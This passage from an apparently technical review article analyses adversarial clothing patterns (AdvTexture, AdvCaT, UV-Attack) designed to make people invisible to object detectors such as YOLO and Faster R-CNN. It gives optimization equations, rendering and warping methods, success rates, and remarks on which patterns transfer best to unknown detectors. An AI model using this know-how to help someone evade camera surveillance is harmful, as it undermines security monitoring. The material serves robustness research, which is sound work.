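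Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because computing Z would require the energy of every possible crop. The generator has to approximate it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{adv}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\tau} \sim q}\big[U(\tilde{\tau})\big] - H(q) + \log Z$$

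Here q is the distribution of the generator's crops. The first part is their average energy, which is the adversarial term. H(q) is their entropy, a measure of variety, and log Z doesn't depend on the generator. Without the entropy term, the best generator would turn every latent into the same crop, and the second stage would have nothing to choose from.

Entropy is hard to compute for pictures. But the generator adds no randomness of its own, so its crops vary only as far as they depend on the latent z. Hu and colleagues therefore replace the entropy with an estimate of the mutual information between crop and latent, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The training problem becomes

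$$\min_{\varphi,\,\omega}\; \mathbb{E}\big[U(\tilde{\tau})\big] - I_{\varphi,\omega}(\tilde{\tau}, z)$$

$$I_{\varphi,\omega} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[-\mathrm{sp}(-T_\omega(\tilde{\tau}, z))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[\mathrm{sp}(T_\omega(\tilde{\tau}, z))\big], \qquad \mathrm{sp}(t) = \log(1 + e^t)$$

where φ stands for the generator's weights and ω for those of a second network, T. This network receives a crop and a latent, and its output should be high if the crop came from that latent and low if the software paired them at random. If the crops all look alike, T can do no better than output 0 every time, and I equals −2 ln 2 ≈ −1.39. If T outputs 5 for every matched pair and −5 for every mismatched one, I rises to about −0.01. The information term thus rewards the generator for turning different latents into recognizably different crops.

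Hu and colleagues call this problem equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence. That is a little loose, since I is only a substitute for the mutual information.

### Stage two: a small pattern that wraps around

A generator trained this way can already produce cloth patterns from random latents. In the second stage, Hu and colleagues freeze its weights and optimize the latent, using only the adversarial term. A garment needs a large latent, so they optimize a grid of 4 × 4 positions (2,048 numbers) and repeat it to fill the larger size.

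The generator still needs a 9 × 9 input, so the software reads the small grid with wrap-around:

$$z_{\text{sample}}[a, b] = z_{\text{local}}\big[(i + a) \bmod 4,\; (j + b) \bmod 4\big], \qquad a, b = 0, \dots, 8$$

The starting row i and column j are random, and "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4. With the rows numbered 0 to 3, a crop that starts at row 3 contains rows 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3. The columns work the same way. The method is called toroidal cropping because joining the top of the grid to the bottom and the left side to the right would form a torus, the surface of a ring.

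In these crops, row 0 follows row 3 just as row 1 follows row 0, so the optimization treats the junction between two copies like any other part of the pattern. To make the cloth, the software repeats the grid as often as necessary and runs the generator over the whole latent so that neighbouring copies blend together.

The small grid also makes the search much easier because it has only 16 starting positions, while a 150-pixel crop from a 900-pixel sheet has more than 560,000. Every crop contains each row and each column at least twice, so it has at least four copies of every latent position. Shifting the crop changes what lies at its borders but removes none of the pattern's elements, which is probably an important reason why AdvTexture tolerates shifts so well.

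### The digital comparison on YOLOv2

For the digital test, Hu and colleagues pasted patterns onto people in the 288 test photographs of the Inria dataset. As in the original test of the cardboard patch, they used the detector's own boxes on the clean photographs as the ground truth.

| Pattern | How it was applied | AP of YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours | random crops | 0.963 |
| Cardboard patch | whole | 0.352 |
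| Cardboard patch, tiled | random crops | 0.827 |
| Pattern of the adversarial T-shirt | whole | 0.744 |
| Pattern of the adversarial T-shirt, tiled | random crops | 0.844 |
| AdvTexture, both stages | random crops | 0.362 |
| Stage one only | random crops | 0.470 |
| Toroidal cropping of pixels, no generator | random crops | 0.664 |

Random pieces of AdvTexture are about as strong as the whole cardboard patch. The 0.010 gap is too small to matter, because a second copy of the cardboard patch, which Hu and colleagues computed with its designers' code, reached only 0.378. The T-shirt pattern may be stronger than it looks here, since Xu and colleagues optimized it on their own videos rather than the Inria photographs.

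The last two rows suggest that the generator matters more than the wrap-around. Stage one alone reaches 0.470, and the search for a repeating latent lowers this by a further 0.108. Toroidal cropping applied directly to a tile of 300 × 300 pixels gives 0.664, slightly worse than the 0.606 of the ordinary sheet of that size, so wrapping around alone makes a pattern repeatable but not stronger. The comparison isn't quite fair to the pixel version, because its crops of 150 × 150 pixels contain only a quarter of the tile, whereas a crop of AdvTexture contains more than two repeats in each direction. Some of the generator's apparent advantage may come from the shorter repeat.

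Separate textures made for three other detectors were less effective in the digital test. They lowered the AP of Faster R-CNN to 0.419, of Mask R-CNN (which extends Faster R-CNN to outline objects as well) to 0.492, and of YOLOv3 to 0.511. Another group, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), confirmed in *DePatch* that cropping weakens the cardboard patch much more than AdvTexture. Random wrap-around crops raised YOLOv2's AP from 18.55 to 81.89 out of 100 for the patch, but only from 25.96 to 36.93 for AdvTexture.

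### Three people turning in front of a camera

In the physical test, two men and one woman wore each garment and slowly turned in a full circle, once in a laboratory and once on a brick walkway. They stood two metres from a camera 1.38 metres above the ground. Hu and colleagues took 32 frames from each video, or 3 × 2 × 32 = 192 frames per garment, and marked the true bounding boxes by hand.

They report a mean attack success rate (ASR), averaged over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, with an intersection over union (IoU) threshold of 0.5. If the only box that meets the IoU threshold has a confidence of 0.45, the frame counts as a miss at the five confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and contributes 5/9 ≈ 0.56. A mean ASR of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the detector missed the wearer in three quarters of the frames at any particular threshold, and it can't be compared with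 the 57% that Xu and colleagues measured at a single threshold of 0.7. The success rate also depends on the IoU threshold. In a digital test of AdvTexture on Faster R-CNN, Hu and colleagues (2023) later found a much lower rate when they accepted looser boxes as detections.

The mean ASR against YOLOv2 depended strongly on the garment:

| Garment | Mean ASR |
|---|---|
| Dress | 0.893 |
| T-shirt | 0.771 |
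| Skirt | 0.287 |
| Random colours | 0.092 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the differences to the area of texture that the camera records. That explanation fits the dress, but the skirt's very low score may also be due to the position of the texture. A skirt leaves the head, chest and arms visible, and these may be enough for the detector to recognize a person. No test varied the area and the position of the texture separately. The garment comparison probably uses only the indoor half of the frames, because the T-shirt's score of 0.771 matches its score in the laboratory alone, while its average over both locations is 0.743.

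The T-shirt had a mean ASR of about 1.0 when seen from directly in front or behind. It was less effective near 90 and 270 degrees, where the camera records the side of the body and only a narrow strip of texture. The average over the full circle therefore combines almost complete evasion from the front and back with much weaker evasion from the sides. Someone who walks straight past a camera shows it this weaker side view at the closest point.

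The older patterns worked only when the wearer faced the camera. Tiled over a shirt, they had some effect from other directions, but their mean ASR stayed below 0.5 at almost every angle. The difference from AdvTexture is even clearer in AP. On the filmed frames, Hu and colleagues measured an AP of 0.359 for AdvTexture, 0.995 for the cardboard patch, 0.996 for the tiled patch, and 0.952 for the tiled T-shirt pattern. A pattern can lower the detector's confidence without lowering AP, as long as the boxes on the wearer still score higher than any wrong boxes. The tiled patterns mostly had this effect, while with AdvTexture the correct box was often missing or ranked below wrong ones.

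Distance weakened the effect, as it did with the checkerboard-based T-shirt. The team filmed the AdvTexture T-shirt at seven distances, and its mean ASR fell from 0.791 at 1.6 metres to 0.257 at 7 metres. A person at 7 metres appears less than a third as tall as at 2 metres, the distance used in the main test. Many surveillance cameras are more than 7 metres from the people they film.

### Results for other detectors

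The team made a separate T-shirt for each of four detectors. The table gives the mean ASR of each shirt against the detector it was designed for.

| Detector | Random colours | AdvTexture, all frames | Laboratory | Walkway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.087 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.714 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.000 | 0.701 | 0.764 | 0.638 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.930 | 0.912 | 0.948 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.855 | 0.832 | 0.878 |

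Hu and colleagues halved the size of the video frames before giving them to YOLOv3, so the shirt may do worse at full resolution than its score of 0.701 suggests. YOLOv3 has three branches, which find large, medium and small objects. The medium branch produced 62.8% of the boxes on the training photographs, so the texture was probably optimized mainly against that branch. People two metres from the camera were too large for it at full resolution. Halving the frames brought them into its range, but someone wearing the shirt can't control the size of a camera's frames.

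A texture's success against other detectors depended on which detector it had been designed for. The YOLOv2 shirt reached 0.526 against YOLOv3 but 0.000 against both Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN shirt reached 0.848 against Mask R-CNN, 0.900 against RetinaNet, and 0.617 against YOLOv2, but only 0.237 against YOLOv3. An attacker who didn't know which detector a camera used would have done better with the Faster R-CNN texture than with the YOLOv2 one. It isn't clear why the effect carries over from Faster R-CNN to YOLOv2 but not from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN.

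### Cloth without a body

Hu and colleagues reduced the 3D problem to a flat one by treating whatever the camera sees of a garment as a crop from a sheet. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) explain the reasoning more fully in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, which describes a shirt meant to fool heat-sensing cameras. A tailor cuts pieces from patterned cloth, and a photograph shows only part of the finished garment. They simulate both steps as one random crop of a repeating pattern, then bend the result with a thin-plate spline (TPS). The same sheet can become a dress or a T-shirt without new optimization or the wearer's measurements.

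The approach accounts well for which part of the cloth is visible, but much more crudely for the shape of that part. Each crop in the optimization is one continuous piece, while a view of a real garment usually combines several. At a side seam, the front and back pieces meet, and their repeats may not line up. A sleeve hangs at its own angle. A deep fold hides a strip of cloth and brings together two areas that were apart on the sheet. Toroidal cropping doesn't prepare the texture for these breaks, although the short repeat probably helps, because even a fairly small area contains most of the pattern. The breaks at the side seams may also contribute to the attack's weakness from the side, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* also found the sides weakest, with clothes optimized on a 3D body.

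The optimization simulates folds only with random TPS warps, which have the same limits as the warps measured from the T-shirt and aren't based on any real garment. Hu and colleagues tested their method without the generator and without the latent search, but not without the warps, so it is unknown whether the warps help or by how much. Wu and colleagues found that random warps made their own pattern less effective.

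The physical test also doesn't show whether the pattern works on heavily creased clothes. The fabric folded naturally, but the wearers turned slowly on the spot, which creases clothes much less than walking, sitting or reaching. The paper concludes that the clothes work when the wearer "turns around or changes postures", but its measurements cover only turning.

AdvTexture may be particularly weak when parts of it are covered. When Cheng and colleagues hid progressively larger parts of the pattern in a digital test, YOLOv2's AP rose to 86.88 for AdvTexture, compared with 74.72 for the cardboard patch. Apparently, a texture can work in every complete crop and still fail when part of the crop is covered, as a wearer's arms constantly do. In later physical tests, Huang and colleagues found that a detector detected people wearing AdvTexture in about 8% of frames when they stood still and 61%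 when they swung their arms. Zhou and colleagues, who simulated people walking, measured a success rate of about 80%, with large variation between sequences.

Hu and colleagues (2023) also describe AdvTexture as very conspicuous and note that it is difficult to make a repeating pattern look natural. They switched to a 3D body model for their next design. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes* describes a 3D method that still shifts the pattern at random, moving the whole texture slightly on the garment at each step to allow for differences in body shape and errors in tailoring.

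## AdvCaT, camouflage clothes designed on a 3D body model

Wang, Zhou and colleagues optimized adversarial logos on 3D bodies in *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* (2020), two years before AdvTexture. Hu and colleagues (2023) also used a 3D body model to design AdvCaT (adversarial camouflage texture), a T-shirt and trousers that look much like ordinary camouflage clothes. They rendered a dressed 3D figure from every side and randomly distorted the clothes so that the pattern wouldn't depend on the exact shape of one model.

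### A logo on three bodies

Wang and colleagues marked a letter-shaped area on the clothes of three human meshes and coloured it on all three from the same flat image. They used a differentiable renderer to draw each figure in front of photographs of streets and parks, and adjusted the flat image by gradient descent to lower the detector's highest confidence score for a person. The image optimized in 3D worked better than a conventional flat patch cut to the same shape, which failed even when seen straight on once the renderer had draped it over the clothes.

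The images showed the figures from only 21 angles, all within 10 degrees of straight on. Over this range, a logo shaped like an H made YOLOv2 miss the figure in 88% of images, and one shaped like a G did so in 67%. For YOLOv3, the rates were 74% and 41%. When Wang and colleagues turned the figures further, the rate for YOLOv2 fell to zero by about 50 degrees, probably because part of the logo was no longer visible.

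To test the logo on a new body, Wang and colleagues optimized it on two of the meshes and rendered it on the third. The mean success rate was 40%, lower than on the bodies used in the optimization. Two bodies cover very little of the variation in people and clothes, so this result is weak evidence of how well a 3D method could work with more variety. They also report success rates of 42% against SSD, another one-stage detector, and 46% against Faster R-CNN, although they had optimized the logo only for YOLOv2. YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 each missed 1% of figures without a logo, but the researchers give no such rate for SSD or Faster R-CNN, so those two detectors may have missed some of the figures even without the logo.

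The logos existed only digitally. Several of the same researchers followed up with *Learning Transferable 3D Adversarial Cloaks for Deep Trained Detectors* (Maesumi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), in which they transferred a patch to human meshes in various poses.

### Rendering a dressed figure from all sides

AdvCaT's pattern covers the T-shirt and trousers of a 3D figure. At each step of the optimization, the software chooses a camera angle and a type of light, distorts the garments and renders the figure. It then pastes the figure at a random size and position onto one of 376 background photographs, runs the detector on the result and adjusts the pattern by gradient descent.

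The software more often chooses camera angles from which the detector is still confident, so more of the optimization goes into the pattern's weak sides. Hu and colleagues also corrected for the printer with the method that was used for the checkerboard-based T-shirt, using 729 printed colours.

### Camouflage with movable regions

To avoid AdvTexture's conspicuous look, Hu and colleagues imitated digital camouflage, which has a few colours in irregular, blocky patches. They noticed that each patch roughly fills a polygon, and that they could generate such polygons with a Voronoi diagram, which divides a plane by assigning every location to the nearest of a set of points. Each colour in AdvCaT has several of these points, called control points, and moving them changes the shapes of the patches.

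With a strict nearest-point rule, a tiny movement of a control point leaves most pixels exactly as they were and abruptly switches a few others. Gradient descent needs gradual changes, so Hu and colleagues give each pixel a probability for every colour instead:

$$w_i(x) = \sum_{j} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - b_{ij} \rVert}{\alpha}\right), \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{w_i(x)}{\sum_k w_k(x)}$$

Here x is the pixel's position, b_ij is the j-th control point of colour i, and α is the smoothing radius. The weight w_i is large if the pixel lies close to a control point of colour i, and p_i is the resulting probability.

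Suppose a pixel is at distance 1 from a red control point and 2 from a green one, and these are the only control points. At a smoothing radius of 1, the weights are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 for red and e⁻² ≈ 0.135 for green, so red has a probability of 0.368/0.503 ≈ 0.73. At a radius of 0.2, the weights are e⁻⁵ and e⁻¹⁰, and red's probability rises to 0.99. A smaller radius brings the soft diagram closer to the strict one.

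The pixel still needs a single colour. One way to draw it at random is to add noise to the logarithm of each probability and take the colour with the highest total:

$$k = \arg\max_i \big(g_i + \log p_i\big), \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

If each u_i is a random number between 0 and 1, the noise g_i follows a Gumbel distribution, and colour i is chosen with probability p_i. In the example with a radius of 1, log p is −0.31 for red and −1.31 for green. If u is 0.5 for red and 0.8 for green, the noise is 0.37 for red and 1.50 for green. The totals are then about 0.05 and 0.19, so the pixel turns green although red was more likely.

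Picking a winner is another abrupt switch, so during optimization Hu and colleagues replace it with a blend called Gumbel-softmax. Each colour gets a share proportional to e^(total/0.3), where 0.3 is the "temperature". The pixel in the example becomes 61% green and 39% red. For testing and printing, the software uses only the winning colour.

Hu and colleagues also let gradient descent adjust the noise. They replace each u with (1 − λ)u_fixed + λu_trained, where u_fixed stays constant, u_trained can vary between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.7. If u_fixed is 0.5, the combined value can lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85, which lets the noise vary by about 2.5. In the example with a radius of 1, green trails red by 1, so the optimization can make that pixel either colour. At a radius of 0.2, green trails by 5, which is too much for the noise to overcome. The control points therefore determine the interiors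 of the patches, while the adjustable noise can reshape their borders.

Raising λ made the pattern more effective but less like camouflage. Another term in the objective pushes control points of the same colour apart, because crowded points would produce very small patches. The choice of colours mattered little, and every palette the team tried had an attack success rate (ASR) above 97% against Faster R-CNN in the digital test.

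Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) object in *AdvTiles* that a limited set of control points makes it hard to refine details within a patch. The adjustable noise only partly addresses this because it has the most influence near the borders.

### Why shifting the cut pieces puts colours in the wrong place

A printed pattern never sits on the wearer exactly as it does on the 3D figure, so the optimization should move the texture around slightly on the garment. The easiest way would be to warp the UV map.

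But the UV map consists of separate cut pieces, so points that meet at a seam on the clothes have empty space between them on the map. When Hu and colleagues applied a mild shear to the whole map, black background appeared on the front of the rendered shirt and orange from the back appeared on the sleeves.

Hu and colleagues solve this with a second map, the "topologically plausible projection" (TopoProj), on which points that are neighbours on the garment remain neighbours. A T-shirt can lie flat without cuts if one of its openings stretches to form the outer edge. The software starts with the cut pieces and slowly pulls matching seam points together, which the researchers call "zipping". As it does so, each triangle acts like a spring that pushes its corners back towards their original arrangement. The software also limits every step so that no triangle turns over. The springs affect only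 the layout of the map, not how the garment later deforms.

Hu and colleagues use the joined map to move points and the map of cut pieces to store colours. The joined map can't replace the map of cut pieces because it stretches some parts of the shirt much more than others. A tailor couldn't sew a shirt from it, and the pattern's resolution would be very uneven.

Suppose a side seam runs between S₁ and S₂, joining a triangle on the front piece whose third corner is F to a triangle on the back piece whose third corner is K.

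| Corner | Cut pieces, front | Cut pieces, back | Joined map |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | (20, 0) | (50, 0) | (0, 0) |
| S₂ | (20, 1) | (50, 1) | (0, 1) |
| F | (19, 0) | – | (−1, 0) |
| K | – | (51, 0) | (1, 0) |

For each pixel of the rendered picture, the software takes five steps:

1. It finds the point A where the line of sight meets the garment, and expresses it as a weighted average of the triangle's corners. These weights are the point's barycentric coordinates. If they are 0.5 for S₁, 0.3 for S₂ and 0.2 for F, then A lies at (19.8, 0.3) on the front piece.
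2. It applies the same weights to the corners on the joined map, which gives point B at (−0.2, 0.3).
3. It moves B with a random thin-plate spline (TPS). If the warp shifts this point by 0.5 to the right, the new point C is at (0.3, 0.3).
4. It finds the triangle that contains C and computes new weights. C has crossed the seam into the back triangle, with weights of 0.4 for S₁, 0.3 for S₂ and 0.3 for K.
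5. It applies these weights to the corners on the cut pieces, which gives point D at (50.3, 0.3), and colours the pixel with the pattern at D.

The front of the shirt now shows a colour from just behind the seam, as if the print had slipped slightly around the body. Shifting the cut pieces directly would have given the point (20.3, 0.3), which is off the edge of the front piece.

### Bending the mesh with a 3D TPS

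The texture warp moves colours over the garment without changing its shape. A second distortion changes the shape with a 3D version of the TPS. The software places control points in the space around the figure, moves each one by a random amount, and computes a smooth warp that moves the corners of the mesh with them. The body and the clothes therefore bend together.

### Random distortion as a model of fabric

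Sliding the texture is a reasonable way to allow for inaccurate sewing, different body shapes and cloth that shifts as the wearer moves. Bending the mesh accounts for some variation in the wearer's outline. Both distortions are random, though, and don't simulate how gravity, stiffness and contact affect fabric.

On a real person, a T-shirt hangs from the shoulders and creases where an arm presses against it. The random warps don't reliably put creases in those places, and they would distort denim and chiffon in the same way. Hu and colleagues' conference slides say that they warp the texture "instead of simulating the movement of 3D vertices", so this warp leaves out hidden layers and shadows, like the flat warps of earlier designs. The 3D TPS does move the vertices, but like the flat TPS, it is too smooth to produce narrow creases.

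The model still clearly improves on a flat picture, because it includes the sides and back of the body, the breaks between the sleeves and the torso, and how light falls on a rounded surface. But the folds in the mesh don't respond to movement, and each optimization step samples new distortions, so the optimization includes no continuous motion. The warps also don't bend the figure's limbs at the joints. *UV-Attack* (2025) describes a later design that averages the detector's response over many poses.

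A test by Zhou and colleagues suggests that fabric stiffness is not AdvCaT's main weakness. They put the pattern on simulated clothes and viewed them from cameras 40 to 70 degrees above the horizontal. The average success rate was low but almost the same for three very different materials: 38.6% on denim, 39.3% on cotton and 39.7% on chiffon.

### How much the distortions help in digital tests

To measure how much each distortion helped, Hu and colleagues optimized four patterns against Faster R-CNN: one with the texture warp, one with the 3D TPS, one with both and one with neither. They tested each pattern on an undistorted figure and at three strengths of distortion. The "mild" strength used the same ranges as the optimization. The "huge" strength doubled the 3D TPS range from 0.15 to 0.3 and widened the texture warp's angular range from 50 to 80.

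The pattern optimized without distortions lost much of its effect as the test distortions grew stronger. Optimizing with the 3D TPS alone reduced this decline, but the ASR still fell considerably at the highest strength. With the texture warp alone, the ASR stayed high at every strength, and adding the 3D TPS raised it only slightly. The texture warp was evidently more useful than the 3D TPS in this test.

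As with the adversarial T-shirt, the test distorts the clothes in the same way as the optimization. Hu and colleagues also put the four patterns on a new 3D figure without distorting it, and the results were consistent with the others. This check is more independent and directly addresses the weakness of the earlier logos, but it uses only one additional figure.

### Three people in printed clothes

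The physical test gives much stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues made three outfits and filmed each of three actors in every outfit, once indoors and once outdoors. The actors turned slowly in a circle, three metres from a camera mounted 1.55 metres above the ground. Taking 32 frames from each video gave 192 frames per outfit.

| Outfit | ASR against Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|
| AdvCaT, optimized with both mesh distortions | 85.94% |
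| AdvCaT, optimized without them | 19.27% |
| Random camouflage | 0% |

The attack succeeded on a frame if the detector produced no box with a confidence of at least 0.5 and an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.1 or more with the wearer's true box. This is a stricter test than the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. The attack success rate was nearly the same indoors (86.46%) and outdoors (85.42%).

The mesh distortions account for 128 of the 165 successful frames. The frames come from only six videos per outfit, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance differences in filming. Both AdvCaT outfits had the same kind of pattern, and Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the distortions. They didn't make outfits with only one of the distortions, so it is unclear whether the texture warp matters as much on real cloth as it does on screen.

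The digital test seems to have underestimated how much leaving out the distortions weakens the attack. The axis of its results chart starts at about 40%, so even under "huge" distortion, the pattern optimized without distortions apparently kept at least twice the 19% ASR it achieved on real clothes. Printing and camera effects may explain some of this difference, but the outfit optimized with distortions lost only about 13 points from its digital ASR of 99.36% with the same printer and camera.

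A pattern's exact position on the body may be part of the explanation. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* describes clothes made with the same rendering method but without the camouflage constraint. In digital tests, their patterns became less effective when shifted on the garment, especially if the optimization hadn't included such shifts. Clothes optimized with random shifts of up to a tenth of the UV map's size reached 96.09% against Faster R-CNN in a physical test with two actors. AdvCaT reached 85.94%, but the 96.09% was measured at an IoU threshold of 0.5, so the difference doesn't show how much the camouflage constraint reduces effectiveness.

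Hu and colleagues' actors were 175 to 178 centimetres tall, so the tests covered little variation in body size. The actors turned slowly, as the wearers of AdvTexture had. The team's slides list a video of someone twisting in the clothes, but no success rate for it.

### Viewing angle and distance

The ASR averaged 85.94% over a full turn. The attack failed in only 27 frames, and even if these had all come from one continuous range of angles, that blind spot would have covered only about 50 degrees. Distance had a clearer effect. The ASR stayed above 61.5% at distances under four metres, but it may still have fallen by more than 20 points from the main test.

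Wang, Long and colleagues later tested AdvCaT on a different 3D figure and found a much less stable effect. They had designed a competing pattern, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they also published the results for random camouflage:

| View | AdvCaT | Random camouflage | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (front) | 49.0% | 24.0% | 25.0 |
| 45° | 19.6% | 14.1% | 5.5 |
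| 90° | 77.0% | 49.3% | 27.7 |
| 135° | 37.2% | 29.5% | 7.7 |
| 180° (back) | 44.9% | 37.6% | 7.3 |
| 270° | 66.5% | 48.4% | 18.1 |
| 3 m | 65.2% | 16.8% | 48.4 |
| 4.5 m | 40.8% | 24.0% | 16.8 |
| 6 m | 42.0% | 30.1% | 11.9 |
| 7.5 m | 33.5% | 30.1% | 3.4 |
| 9 m | 29.1% | 32.2% | −3.1 |

AdvCaT appears to work best from the side, although that was the weakest view in physical tests of other full-coverage clothes. This is largely because the detector also missed nearly half of the figures in random camouflage from the side. AdvCaT is weakest from diagonal views, where it beat random camouflage by only five to eight points. At nine metres, it did no better than random camouflage.

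These numbers may understate how well AdvCaT works in general. In the same paper's main comparison, on the detector YOLOv5, AdvCaT reached 73.6% and random camouflage 12.8%. All five results by distance are below 73.6%, so the settings must have differed. But when Wang, Long and colleagues filmed people in printed clothes, they again found that AdvCaT's effect varied widely with the viewing angle. The original physical test used Faster R-CNN at three metres, and its high average may not hold far beyond those conditions.

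### Transfer between detectors

Hu and colleagues optimized separate patterns for Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and Deformable DETR. Deformable DETR is a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another. The table gives the digital ASR of each pattern against six detectors, including DETR, the predecessor of Deformable DETR.

| Tested on | Pattern for Faster R-CNN | Pattern for YOLOv3 | Pattern for Deformable DETR | Random camouflage |
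|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 99.36% | 23.74% | 71.73% | 0.85% |
| Mask R-CNN | 92.22% | 12.72% | 43.99% | 0.50% |
| Deformable DETR | 65.11% | 27.28% | 88.77% | 5.76% |
| DETR | 36.05% | 15.57% | 48.19% | 4.95% |
| YOLOv3 | 28.21% | 94.59% | 23.26% | 3.31% |
| YOLOv2 | 18.05% | 20.33% | 16.38% | 2.10% |

(The paper's main text gives 23.26% for the Faster R-CNN pattern on YOLOv3, apparently by mistake, since the full results list that number for the Deformable DETR pattern.)

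The effect carries over best from Faster R-CNN to its extension, Mask R-CNN, as it did with AdvTexture. Although Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR differ considerably in design, each pattern reached at least 65% against the other's detector. The YOLOv3 pattern transferred poorly to every other detector, even to YOLOv2, its direct predecessor. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that transfer is a limitation and suggest optimizing against several detectors at once. All of these results come from rendered figures, and printed clothes would probably transfer less well.

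### How natural the clothes look

In the naturalness study, 93 people aged 18 to 57 rated pictures of eight T-shirts, shown in random order, from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). All the pictures used the same digital garment, so only the pattern differed.

| Pattern | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Common clothing texture | 6.08 |
| Common camouflage | 5.05 |
| AdvCaT | 4.89 |
| "Naturalistic" patch from an image-generating network | 2.54 |
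| Cardboard patch | 2.05 |
| Pattern of the adversarial T-shirt | 1.75 |
| AdvTexture for YOLO | 1.72 |
| AdvTexture for Faster R-CNN | 1.69 |

Hu and colleagues found that AdvCaT scored significantly higher than each of the other five adversarial patterns. It scored only 0.16 below common camouflage. With 93 raters and a standard deviation of 1.39 in the ratings of each pattern, that difference could easily be due to chance.

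However, camouflage itself scored a full point lower than the common clothing texture, and AdvCaT is unlikely to look more ordinary than the style it imitates. The raters also saw AdvCaT on the same page as several garish patterns, which may have made it look more normal. They judged only a T-shirt, while the physical test paired the T-shirt with matching camouflage trousers.

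## UV-Attack and AdvTiles, with many body poses or one fixed body

The 3D figure used to optimize AdvCaT's pattern did not change pose. *UV-Attack*, by Li, Liang and Xiao, replaces that figure with a movable model of a person and optimizes the pattern over thousands of poses. For AdvTiles, Wang, Long and colleagues kept the body still and varied only the camera, the light and the background. Both groups report that their printed clothes evade detection from many directions, so it is unclear how much of a wearer's movement the optimization has to include.

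### A movable model of one person

Li and colleagues first film the person who will wear the clothes. They then train a neural network to draw that person from new angles and in new poses, using a method from *UV Volumes for Real-time Rendering of Editable Free-view Human Performance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022). A pose is a list of 72 numbers that describe how the joints of a standard body model, SMPL, are rotated. For each pixel, the network predicts which of 24 body parts is visible and which point on that part's flat texture supplies the colour.

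This works like a UV map, but it follows the body's surface instead of the cut pieces of a garment. Because the colours are separate from the shape, Li and colleagues can swap the pattern without retraining the network. Rendering an edited image takes less than half a second, compared with 15 minutes to five hours for the three other movable models they timed. The speed matters because the optimization needs tens of thousands of images.

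The pattern comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture. Gradient descent adjusts the initial noise, and the software repeats the resulting picture over the clothes.

### Averaging over poses

Li and colleagues call their objective the expectation over pose transformation. It is expectation over transformation (EoT) with the wearer's pose added to the random changes:

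$$\min_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\,\eta,\,\tau,\,b}\big[\, f\big(x(z, \theta, \eta, \tau, b)\big) \,\big]$$

Here z is the generator's initial noise, θ the pose, η the camera position, τ the light and b the background. The rendered image is x, and f is the detector's confidence in the box that overlaps the true box most, as in AdvCaT. The procedure has five steps:

1. A program estimates the wearer's pose in each frame of the video. Li and colleagues add poses from MPII, a public collection of labelled photographs, so that the pattern isn't limited to what the wearer did on film.
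2. They fit a Gaussian mixture to these poses. This is a probability distribution made of several bell-shaped clusters.
3. The software draws a random number u for each pose value from the mixture and converts it with θ = a tanh(u) + b, where a is now half the permitted range and b its midpoint. If an elbow could bend from 0 to 150 degrees, both would be 75. A draw of 0 gives 75 degrees, a draw of 1 gives 132, and a draw of 3 gives almost 150. No draw can bend the joint too far.
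4. It renders the person in that pose with a random light and background. The camera may be in any horizontal direction and up to 30 degrees above the horizontal.
5. It runs the detector, averages the confidence over a batch of images and adjusts z.

Each of 300 rounds uses 100 new poses, or 30,000 in total.

Suppose pattern A lowers the detector's confidence to 0.1 when the wearer stands still but only to 0.9 when the wearer raises their arms, while pattern B lowers it to 0.3 in both poses. Optimizing for the standing pose alone selects A. Optimizing for the average over both poses selects B, because its average confidence is 0.3 and A's is 0.5. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, A hides the wearer only in the standing pose, while B hides them in both.

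The mixture describes human movement fairly loosely. Within each cluster, the 72 numbers vary independently, so the mixture captures the link between the left arm and the right leg in walking only if different clusters happen to represent different stages of a stride. The software also draws each pose independently of the one before it.

### What a posed body leaves out about loose cloth

The wearer's pose determines where the sleeves and trouser legs are, how foreshortened the pattern on a raised forearm looks, and whether an arm hides part of the chest. With tight clothes, pose determines most of what the camera sees.

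Loose clothes also move relative to the body. When someone in a loose shirt raises both arms, the hem rises and cloth that covered the belly slides up over the ribs. A body-based texture can't follow the cloth, so its pattern stays on the belly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method works on clothes that roughly fit the body but fails on loose ones. They trained the network using DensePose, a program that matches the pixels of a person to points on a body surface, and the network can't correct DensePose's mistakes on loose clothes. They also saw textures slide unnaturally over trousers, and suggest adding an explicit model of cloth.

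The network learns something about clothes from the footage, since its textures vary with the pose. In one example, it reproduced a belt that was visible only when the performer raised an arm. But UV-Attack covers these textures with its own pattern, which probably removes many of the recorded wrinkles. It then imitates cloth distortion with a random thin-plate spline (TPS), as earlier designs did.

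The person's appearance is also less accurate in poses that the cameras never recorded. For one performer, Chen and colleagues measured a visible difference from real images of 0.036 in filmed poses and 0.073 in new ones. UV-Attack therefore adds much information about limbs, but its model of fabric is no more based on physics than AdvCaT's.

### The test on unseen poses

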